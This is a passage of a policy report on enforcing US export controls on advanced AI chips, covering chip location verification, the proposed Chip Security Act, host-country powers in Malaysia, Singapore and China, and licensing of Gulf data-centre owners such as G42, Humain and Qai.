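A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip could not be there. If a second server, this one in Jakarta, gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km of Jakarta, where all the land is Indonesian.

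The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip is normally much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to handle the message. A slow reply therefore does not show that the chip is far away, though a quick one is good evidence that it is near the server. The method is also less reliable near borders. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is about 25 km from central Singapore, which changes the reply time by only a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using data about the network as a further check.

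Even a perfect location reading would not show who owns a chip, who is using it or for what purpose, all of which matter under US export law. The reading would not change if a Malaysian company sold its servers to the firm next door or rented them to a developer in Shanghai. Location verification can therefore help detect smuggling, but it does almost nothing to enforce the November rule on remote access, which depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer lists that Nvidia reportedly demands before delivery are more useful for that.

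The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, or $2.50–12.50 per chip per year if a million chips used them. They also note that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Researchers have built a basic prototype of location verification on H100s, and Nvidia has its own version. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia's version could indicate which country a chip was running in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. It uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing. PC Guide compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address, which usually gives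 the right country but often the wrong town. The 100,000 chips now under Fleet Intelligence are the closest thing so far to a large trial, but Nvidia has not said how many of them report a location or how often that location is wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the US Secretary of Commerce require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It was not yet law on 9 December, but according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was expected to pass that bill within days, the article reported.

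The Act's effect on suppliers would depend on which kind of verification the Commerce Department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. If the department accepted written statements, suppliers would learn little more than they do now, but a signal requirement would mean that chips had to report their location when they came online, whether or not their owners agreed.

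The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Foster has an interest in the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to the magazine. But his account is easy to believe, because Nvidia had already announced a product that estimates location and has since made it compulsory for some customers. The industry has a better argument about scale, since a method that works on a prototype may produce too many false alarms across millions of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies cannot demand proof from a global deployment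 while opposing deployment.

### Whether chips should have an off switch

When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Tom's Hardware noted that the company could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip, though the data might help to trace how the chip got there. Some advocates of export controls want more than monitoring. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate, and that a system verify the licence before they can connect.

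The case for making chips require authorisation to run is that the United States cannot seize servers abroad without the host country's help. Smuggled chips would be worth little if they could not be authorised. Withholding authorisation could also take effect within hours, whereas refusing to sell replacement chips may take years to have an effect.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch disables a device remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia also said that its monitoring software only sends readings and gives the company no way to act on a customer's machines.

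In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in chips. Nvidia denied the allegations. The episode gave Nvidia a commercial reason to oppose an off switch, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that the US government could disable. Having that motive does not make its security argument wrong.

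Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch that works on every chip, because anyone who stole the means to use it could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. It is weaker against a licence that the buyer knows about and that covers only specific chips. A host country may see little difference between the two, because if its national data centre needed American permission every few months to keep running, the United States could shut it down by letting that permission lapse.

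*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft Chip Security Act did not require kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study. The Foundation for American Innovation, which backs the Act, also says the bill does not call for kill switches.

An owner cannot fully check Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a hidden switch, because Nvidia publishes the code of its monitoring agent but not of most of the firmware inside the chips. The owner therefore has to rely partly on Nvidia's word and on the fact that Nvidia would lose many sales if such a switch were found.

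### Who operates the machine

What a supplier such as Nvidia can see and do after delivery depends on who owns and operates the data centre, even when the chips are identical. If one company owns and operates everything, Nvidia can deal with that company alone about software, records and visits. In colocation, the tenant can install monitoring software, but the landlord controls access to the building, so a site inspection needs the cooperation of both.

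NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* explains that the agent runs on the server itself, but with bare metal the customer controls the server's software. A neocloud that has promised Nvidia to run the agent may therefore need its customer's agreement, and that customer could be the company that Nvidia or BIS wants to know about. The neocloud can require customers to allow the agent in its rental contracts, but it then has to enforce them.

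A cloud provider that manages the software itself can install the agent without asking each customer. Nvidia would learn much more about those customers from the provider's records than from the agent's reports.

### The supplier's commercial interest

Stricter checks on customers can reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could lower Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia also has up to $32 billion in potential commitments to buy services from neoclouds, so it may have a financial stake in the success of the customers it is supposed to screen.

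Nvidia's record gives some reason for concern. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that its AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In 2026 US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Nvidia had approved Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud now under US investigation, as a partner within four days of its creation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In 2025 Nvidia also led a successful lobbying effort to remove an earlier export control measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

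Nvidia's own limits have been looser than the government's. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule that Nvidia's sales staff passed on verbally in the weeks before BIS acted. Under new contracts, cloud providers had to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. A provider with 12,000 H100s could have rented about 5,880 to Chinese customers under that rule, nearly eight times the 757 that BIS now allows without a licence. But some distributors now refuse to supply any neocloud that rents to Chinese companies.

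Nvidia has reason to check carefully, since a serious breach could bring penalties or tighter controls on all its sales. But it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate about smuggling, and a policy adopted under such pressure may weaken when the pressure eases. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to carry out checks alongside exporters and BIS staff. No such system exists yet, and auditors would still need the owner or the host country to let them into the building.

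## What a host country can do with a data centre on its soil

A host country can send its officers into an ordinary data centre on its territory, which neither Nvidia nor BIS can do without its consent. It can also refuse a project land or electricity, stop chips at the port and arrest people. Most of these powers apply to the building or the physical chips. They are weaker against an operator whose engineers work abroad, and weaker still against an end user who has never entered the country.

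The table lists the host's powers in roughly the order in which a project meets them.

| Power | Building | Chips | Operator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | Yes, if a foreign investor buys or builds it | Rarely | Yes, if a foreign investor buys into it | No |
| Land and grid permits | Yes | Only by limiting total power | Through permit conditions | No |
| Import and customs rules | No | Yes, at the border | If it imports or exports the chips | No |
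| Operating licences | Yes | If the licence requires a count | Yes | If the licence requires customer records |
| Data and security law | Through security standards | No | Yes | Partly, through rules on its data |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes, officers can count them | Through its local records | Only through the operator's records |
| Police powers | Yes | As evidence | People within the country | People within the country |
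| Seizure | Yes | Yes | Equipment, but not passwords held abroad | No |

### Before the chips arrive

Investment screening lets a government review a foreign company's plan to buy or build something sensitive, and block the plan or attach conditions. Many screening laws focus on share purchases. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, for example, an investor needs approval before taking more than 25% of a company in certain fields, including artificial intelligence and some data infrastructure. Such a law is more likely to apply to a foreign partner that buys into a joint venture than to a foreign tenant that rents a data hall, even if the tenant brings all the chips.

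The project then needs land and a grid connection. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and resumed in 2022 under tight limits. Many developers went to neighbouring Malaysia instead. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. Much of this must still be unbuilt, since Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, and the industry puts present capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of the total. Malaysia therefore still has a chance to set conditions for most of its future data centres before they connect to the grid.

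But power is a crude way to control computing. A 20-megawatt connection limits how many chips a site can run, not who uses them. Operators may also reserve more electricity than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that some had signed for large amounts in advance, with half the capacity meant for Chinese clients, because the likely profit could outweigh the penalty for not using it. If US rules now keep those clients away, the grid company will have set aside power that they never use.

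### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

A host can require a permit for chips that enter the country, chips that leave it, or both. Malaysia controls only those that leave. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced, in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that anyone exporting these chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would immediately need a permit.

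For now, MITI treats the permit as compulsory for every shipment, but the legal basis is narrower than its announcement. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. The clause requires an exporter to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the clause concerns links to weapons of mass destruction. A company that sent a few H100s to Taiwan for repair could argue that it suspected no such link and needed no permit. MITI presented the measure as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list, which would settle whether they need a permit.

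Malaysia's permit rule applies only when chips leave the country, so it covers smuggling but not remote access. For example, a Malaysian company that owns 1,000 H100s in Johor needs a Malaysian permit to drive them across the causeway to Singapore, and normally a US licence as well. If it sells them to a Malaysian firm in the next building, it needs no Malaysian permit, but since November 2026 it has needed a US licence. If it keeps the chips and starts renting all of them to a developer in Shanghai, Malaysia again requires nothing, but the United States may require a licence because the number exceeds 757.

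The permit rule was publicly tested in November 2026, after allegations that Megaspeed had used its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, to get Nvidia chips to Chinese users. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said he had no plans to investigate. If a company bought chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) describes a wider review under domestic law that followed within the week. The two positions are compatible because companies can legally use the chips in Malaysia but need a permit to export them. But sixteen months after the permit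 rule began, officials still had to find out whether the chips were in Malaysia.

One reason may be that Malaysia does not license imports, so it has no ready count to compare with the chips installed in a data centre. It does have customs declarations, and Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, notes that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. But the declarations help only if someone compares the chips declared on arrival with the machines on site.

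### China's limits on foreign chips

China has used its control over public money to keep foreign chips out of state-funded data centres. In late 2025 it told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Jakarta Post (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

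The condition applies to a large share of the industry. A Reuters review of government tenders, cited by TechInformed, found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. A company that builds entirely with private money falls outside the reported guidance, but it still has to get its chips through customs. Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* notes that Chinese ports had cracked down on Nvidia imports a month earlier. The authorities had not published the directive, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly they have applied it or whether they have changed it since the United States relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026.

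Few other hosts could do the same. China has domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, even if their chips are slower. If Malaysia banned American chips from its data centres, most of its new projects would probably go elsewhere.

### Operating licences and data law

A company must hold an operating licence for as long as it does business, so the host can add conditions after construction. Licensing is the most promising way for a host to learn about end users, because a licence can require the operator to keep customer records and show them to officials. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia does not require its data centres to reveal their end users, although the industry estimates that about half of present capacity serves the Chinese market.

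Johari said in November that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. The government wants companies that plan new data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips they will bring in. That would give customs the count it lacks, but Malaysia still wouldn't know who was using the chips in Johor unless the law also covered customers.

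A host can also put pressure on operators informally. When the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List in November, Malaysia's investment agency advised every data centre operator in the country not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This went further than the US list, since leasing empty space is not normally an export. The notice was only advice, but operators that want approval for future buildings have good reason to follow it.

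Data law acts mainly on the operator. It can require certain data to stay in the country, set security standards, or compel a provider to hand over a customer's files. It can also stop the operator from helping a foreign government. China's 2021 Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An operator under a law like this would need approval before sending its customer logs to BIS, even if it had promised to send them as a condition of its chip licence.

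### Inspection, by the host and by its guests

Officers who visit a data centre can count the servers, read their serial numbers and compare them with the import papers. They learn much less about remote users, whom they can identify only from the operator's records. Malaysia's trade ministry routinely visits data centres, including those where Speedmatrix is a tenant. In November, the ministry had to explain that a visit did not mean it had cleared the company of wrongdoing.

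The host also decides whether to admit foreign inspectors. On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore that the Singapore government describes as voluntary. Singaporean officials took part, according to the American account reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through this check, although its own police had been investigating the company since February.

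The two governments now want a more regular arrangement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that they were working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He gave no details. A standing agreement on inspections would let BIS check chips on a schedule, and Singapore could still keep American officials out of any site it had not agreed to.

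### How Singapore prosecutes fraud instead

Singapore does not enforce unilateral export controls, which another state imposes without wider international agreement. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) restates this policy, but adds that Singapore expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone evading them through fraud. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that carry up to 20 years in prison, including fraud by false representation in buying servers.

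Fraud law can give an American rule some effect in Singapore even if Singapore hasn't adopted it. A server maker that has to obey US law asks its buyer where the machines will go and who will use them. If the buyer lies, it may have defrauded the seller under Singaporean law. But if the seller never asks, or the buyer answers truthfully and the seller ships anyway, Singapore has no fraud to prosecute.

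A host country also needs evidence, much of which may be abroad. In the Megaspeed investigation, servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The police asked the American server maker Supermicro for records, then repeatedly asked the US authorities for help, but got limited cooperation from both. This is an awkward failure on the part of the US, whose officials want host countries to do more against diversion. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) quotes Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, as saying that law enforcement agencies "often have reasons" for withholding information. One reason may be the separate American prosecution of people linked to Supermicro.

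A host country's police have strong powers over people, but only within its borders. Singapore's police impounded the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while they investigated. They found too little evidence for charges over the declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Six other people remain under investigation, and none of them has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

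### What seizure yields

A state can seize chips as evidence or confiscate them after a conviction. It can also expropriate a data centre (take it into public ownership), though international law generally requires it to compensate a foreign owner. In each case the state gains the machines, but not necessarily the means to log in. An administrator abroad could close accounts and stop every job before officers reached the racks. Operators also commonly encrypt stored data.

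The host can try to compel people to help. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, for example, lets police demand the information needed to decrypt data if the Public Prosecutor authorises it. Such an order works on an engineer who lives in Singapore and knows the key, but does little against one who lives abroad. The local technicians who replace broken parts may not have the keys.

The computing power is less well protected than the data. A state with good engineers and physical control of ordinary servers could probably wipe them, install its own software and use the chips with drivers it already had. It could not keep the cloud service running for existing customers. An American company that lost a data centre this way would have no obvious means of disabling the chips, unless chips come to need a licence to run, as Bill Foster proposes.

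A host country that seized thousands of chips would still need people who know how to run them as one cluster. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the Gulf states as rich in energy and capital but in need of American chips and technical talent. The host would also have to manage without Nvidia's software updates and spare parts.

### The price of coercion

In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A host offers generous terms to attract a mine or an oil field, but once the company has invested, it cannot move what it has built, and the host can demand more. A data centre's building and power supply fit this pattern well, but its chips do not, because their owner has to keep importing replacements. A host that forced an operator to hand over control might get better terms on the current chips but lose access to the next ones.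 BIS could treat the takeover as an unlicensed transfer, refuse later licence applications and add the new operator to the Entity List.

Malaysia's experience in November 2026 suggests how quickly this dependence takes effect. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of the year. Before the United States had issued its new rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One banker said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Johari said that Malaysian operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had a strong commercial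 reason to support the American rule, although it had no legal duty to do so.

Host countries can also put pressure on suppliers and their governments. A supplier's government that refuses chips too readily gives hosts a reason to buy Chinese ones, and American cloud companies need foreign land and electricity. A host with plenty of spare power and several interested suppliers can bargain for more than a host that depends on a single American tenant.

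### Data embassies

Some hosts offer to give up part of their authority in order to attract foreign users. Estonia has kept copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects the premises much like an embassy, so that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a broader scheme in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of facility:

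- In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, under its own law.
- In an extended hub, a company would operate the data centre under the foreign country's law, by agreement with that country.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve customers whose data fell under the law of an approved foreign state.

The first two would need a treaty or similar agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest country. A company that feared Saudi data requests might find any of the three attractive. It would still be relying on Saudi Arabia to keep its promise, because the building would stand on Saudi land and draw power from the Saudi grid.

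US export law would still cover the chips in a data embassy, but it could be harder to enforce. If India ran a private hub near Riyadh and the agreement barred Saudi officers from entering, BIS might need India's consent as well as Saudi Arabia's to check the servers. The US would therefore want inspection rights written into the agreement or the chip licence before the chips shipped.

### Protection from attack

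A landlord's fences and guards are meant to stop intruders, while stopping drones and missiles is the host country's job. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Cloud customers lost service as a result. Although Amazon is an American company and controlled the servers, it had to rely on the two host countries' air defences to protect the buildings.

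Spreading work over several sites is a common safeguard against fire or power failure, but it helps less if one attack can damage several sites in the same region. Moving data to another country may then be safest, if the host's data law allows it. A host that wants to preserve the data and keep the investment may have to relax that law in an emergency and pay for air defence around data centres whose chips it does not own.

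## Data centres built and owned by a single company

Amazon plans to open a $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia, a group of data centres filled with its own servers. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans a network of data centres where it will own and run the chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes both plans. The two companies may use identical Nvidia processors on the same power grid, but the US government can give Amazon orders directly, while it has to influence Humain mainly through the chips that Humain still wants to buy.

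Both plans are forms of greenfield ownership, but Amazon's sites are American-owned and Humain's are locally owned. Amazon's region may turn out to be partly colocation if Amazon leases any of the buildings. "One company" usually means one corporate group. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) explains that G42, the largest AI company in the United Arab Emirates, builds data centres through one subsidiary, Khazna, and rents out computing through another, Core42.

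### Who controls what at each kind of site

| Question | American-owned site | Locally owned site |
|---|---|---|
| Who has title to the chips? | The US company or its local subsidiary | The local company, often with the state as a main shareholder |
| Who can physically reach them? | The company's staff and guards, and the host's officers | The same, plus American inspectors if the licence and the host allow them in |
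| Who holds administrator rights? | The US company's engineers, many of them abroad | The local company's engineers, mostly in the host country |
| Who knows the end user? | The US company | The local company, and US officials if it has to report to them |
| Whose law binds the owner? | The host's law and the whole of US law | The host's law, and US export law because of the chips |
| Who can stop the service? | The US company, one customer at a time and from abroad; the host, by cutting the power | The local company, one customer at a time; the host, by an order to the company or by cutting the power |

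The most important difference between American and foreign owners is legal. Suppose BIS suspects that a company in Dubai is a front for a Shanghai developer and is renting 300 Blackwell Ultra chips in Riyadh, where the limit without a licence is 200. If Amazon owns the chips, US prosecutors can demand its customer records. The Cloud Act of 2018 requires American technology companies to hand them over in a criminal investigation even if they are stored abroad, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Amazon could also close the account from Seattle the same day. If Humain owns the chips, BIS can ask for whatever reports Humain promised in return for its licence, but it needs help from Humain or the Saudi government to do anything more.

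A host government has more control over a data centre when it has close ties to the owner than when the owner is a foreign company such as Amazon. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Saudi Arabia's Humain, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42. These governments can settle most matters with the companies without the permits and inspections they would need to use on Amazon. They can also direct the chips to their own universities and ministries, and keep them running if American companies leave the country.

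However, this closeness makes the host less credible as an enforcer of American rules. Singapore's police could investigate Megaspeed, a private company, with little political risk, but the police in Abu Dhabi seem less likely to investigate a company whose chairman is the national security adviser.

Nvidia can refuse to sell chips to either kind of owner, but it has arranged to monitor locally owned sites more closely after delivery. Its Fleet Intelligence requirement probably covers Core42 but not Amazon.

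### How the United States licensed each kind of owner

The Gulf is a good place to compare the two kinds of owner because US officials had to decide on both at the same time, in the same countries and with the same worry about China.

In May 2025, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the Trump administration was considering a deal for 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. Over three years, that makes 1.5 million chips, with 300,000 for G42. The report put G42's share at the computing power of 1 to 1.5 million H100s. A Blackwell Ultra chip has about 3.8 times the total processing performance (TPP, the US measure) of an H100, so 300,000 of them would equal about 1.1 million H100s, which fits that range.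 The total was around four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42.

The first US licences to ship Nvidia's AI chips to the UAE, in October 2025, covered only American companies such as Oracle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the chips could go only to data centres run by approved American operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

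G42 said that it could safely own such chips too, and told Semafor that its security exceeded licence conditions. The company screened its customers, staff and visitors, and barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centres. It kept the computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker could not use one to get into the other. It also watched for jumps in computing that might mean a customer was training a very large model. Since these measures already met industry standards, G42 could add little more. Its ownership, or the bargaining over Emirati investment in the United States, probably delayed its licences more than any gap in its security. The risk analyst Rachel Ziemba suggested another cause, "bandwidth issues" in the administration.

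After a wait of about six weeks, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain on 19 November to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The GB300 is a Blackwell Ultra product. The allowance was about a third of G42's share for one year under the reported deal, and nearly twice Humain's first Nvidia order of 18,000. The Middle East Institute notes that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 such chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts.

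Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. Chavez, writing a month earlier, expected the licences to forbid Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. According to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*, G42 said its chips would run under the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls that the department had approved. The Middle East Institute wants the department to publish its conditions so that other buyers can plan for them. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions are any good.

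### The UAE rule of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable country group. Some news reports described advanced chips as licence-free for the whole country, but Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that BIS still has to approve each recipient by name. The rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips and then exempts:

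- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, with no end date.

The exemption applies only if BIS has approved both the company that receives the chips and every end user. BIS generally uses "end user" here to mean whoever receives and uses the physical equipment, so renting out computing online probably does not break this condition, but handing servers over to a customer could. BIS's controls on end uses still apply under the exemption, so an approved company must also follow the November rule on Chinese remote users.

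The rule sets no expiry date for an American company planning a data centre in Abu Dhabi, although BIS could still amend the list. G42 and Core42 had just under nine months, and if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to keep their status. An Emirati company that is not on the list, even a state-owned one, must apply for approval or for an ordinary licence. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request for approval, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

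The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences. The UAE had helped the United States in its war with Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the new rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. No published evidence suggests that G42's security had become much better than Humain's.

### Qatar's quota

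Qatar's deal follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) confirms the reported split. The department has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qai, the state AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets conditions on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

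Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the 200,000 chips as going to data centres that American companies own. The official word is "operated", which covers many more arrangements. Microsoft would still qualify if it operated chips in a hall that it rents from a Qatari landlord, or even chips that a Qatari fund has paid for. The US government appears to care more about who holds the administrator rights than about who owns the building.

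According to the same article, the order is larger than the 35,000 chips that the United States approved for each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025. But those approvals were for one local company in each country, and American companies in the UAE had separate licences. Qai's 100,000 chips are therefore the fair comparison, and they are still nearly three times as many.

| Date | Decision | Local owners | American companies |
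|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Reported UAE framework | Up to 100,000 chips a year for G42 | Up to 400,000 a year |
| October 2025 | First UAE licences | None | Billions of dollars' worth |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain authorisations | Up to 35,000 each | Not covered |
| July 2026 | UAE rule | G42 and Core42, until April 2027 | Eight companies, with no end date |
| November 2026 | Qatar deal | Up to 100,000 for Qai through 2028 | Up to 200,000 through 2028 |

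Each time the United States divided a quota, American companies got most of it, although their share fell from four-fifths in the UAE to two-thirds in Qatar. In the UAE, they also got their licences first and with longer terms.

### What has arrived

Far fewer chips have arrived than these quotas allow, though the exact number is hard to establish. In May 2026, six months after the authorisations, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached his country. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* repeats his statement, which does not specify how many chips arrived or which company received them.

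The first 500 megawatts of the UAE–US AI Campus, which G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, are expected to come online in 2026, according to the same page. By early December, G42 had finished two buildings totalling 200 megawatts and was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At the Middle East Institute's rate of chips per megawatt, they could hold about 100,000 chips, far more than the 35,000 that G42 could buy under its 2025 authorisation. The rest would have to come from G42's purchases since July or from American companies. OpenAI and other American firms will run much of the computing there, so the campus is not a pure case of local ownership.

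Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, has deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria was not on BIS's list in July, so it would have needed a licence or a later approval for any of the chips it installed in the UAE. Its expansion also includes a data centre in the United States, where chips need no export licence.

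In Saudi Arabia, Humain was using AMD's MI355X chips by the end of August 2026 to serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027.

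In early December, Qatar's deal was only two weeks old, and the Commerce Department had promised to authorise exports but had not announced any shipments. Qai already had some chips, which it was installing in October with a Qatari company called MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). If MEEZA provides the building, part of Qai's computing is colocation.

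### The case for trusting a local owner

Supporters of local ownership argue that a Gulf company will keep its promises because it will still need American chips. If it broke a condition to win one profitable Chinese customer, it might lose access to every later generation of processors. They add that smuggling is easy to detect. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time of the 2025 deals, said that someone could be sent to the data centre to "count the server racks". At 72 chips per rack, G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks, which one inspector could count in a day.

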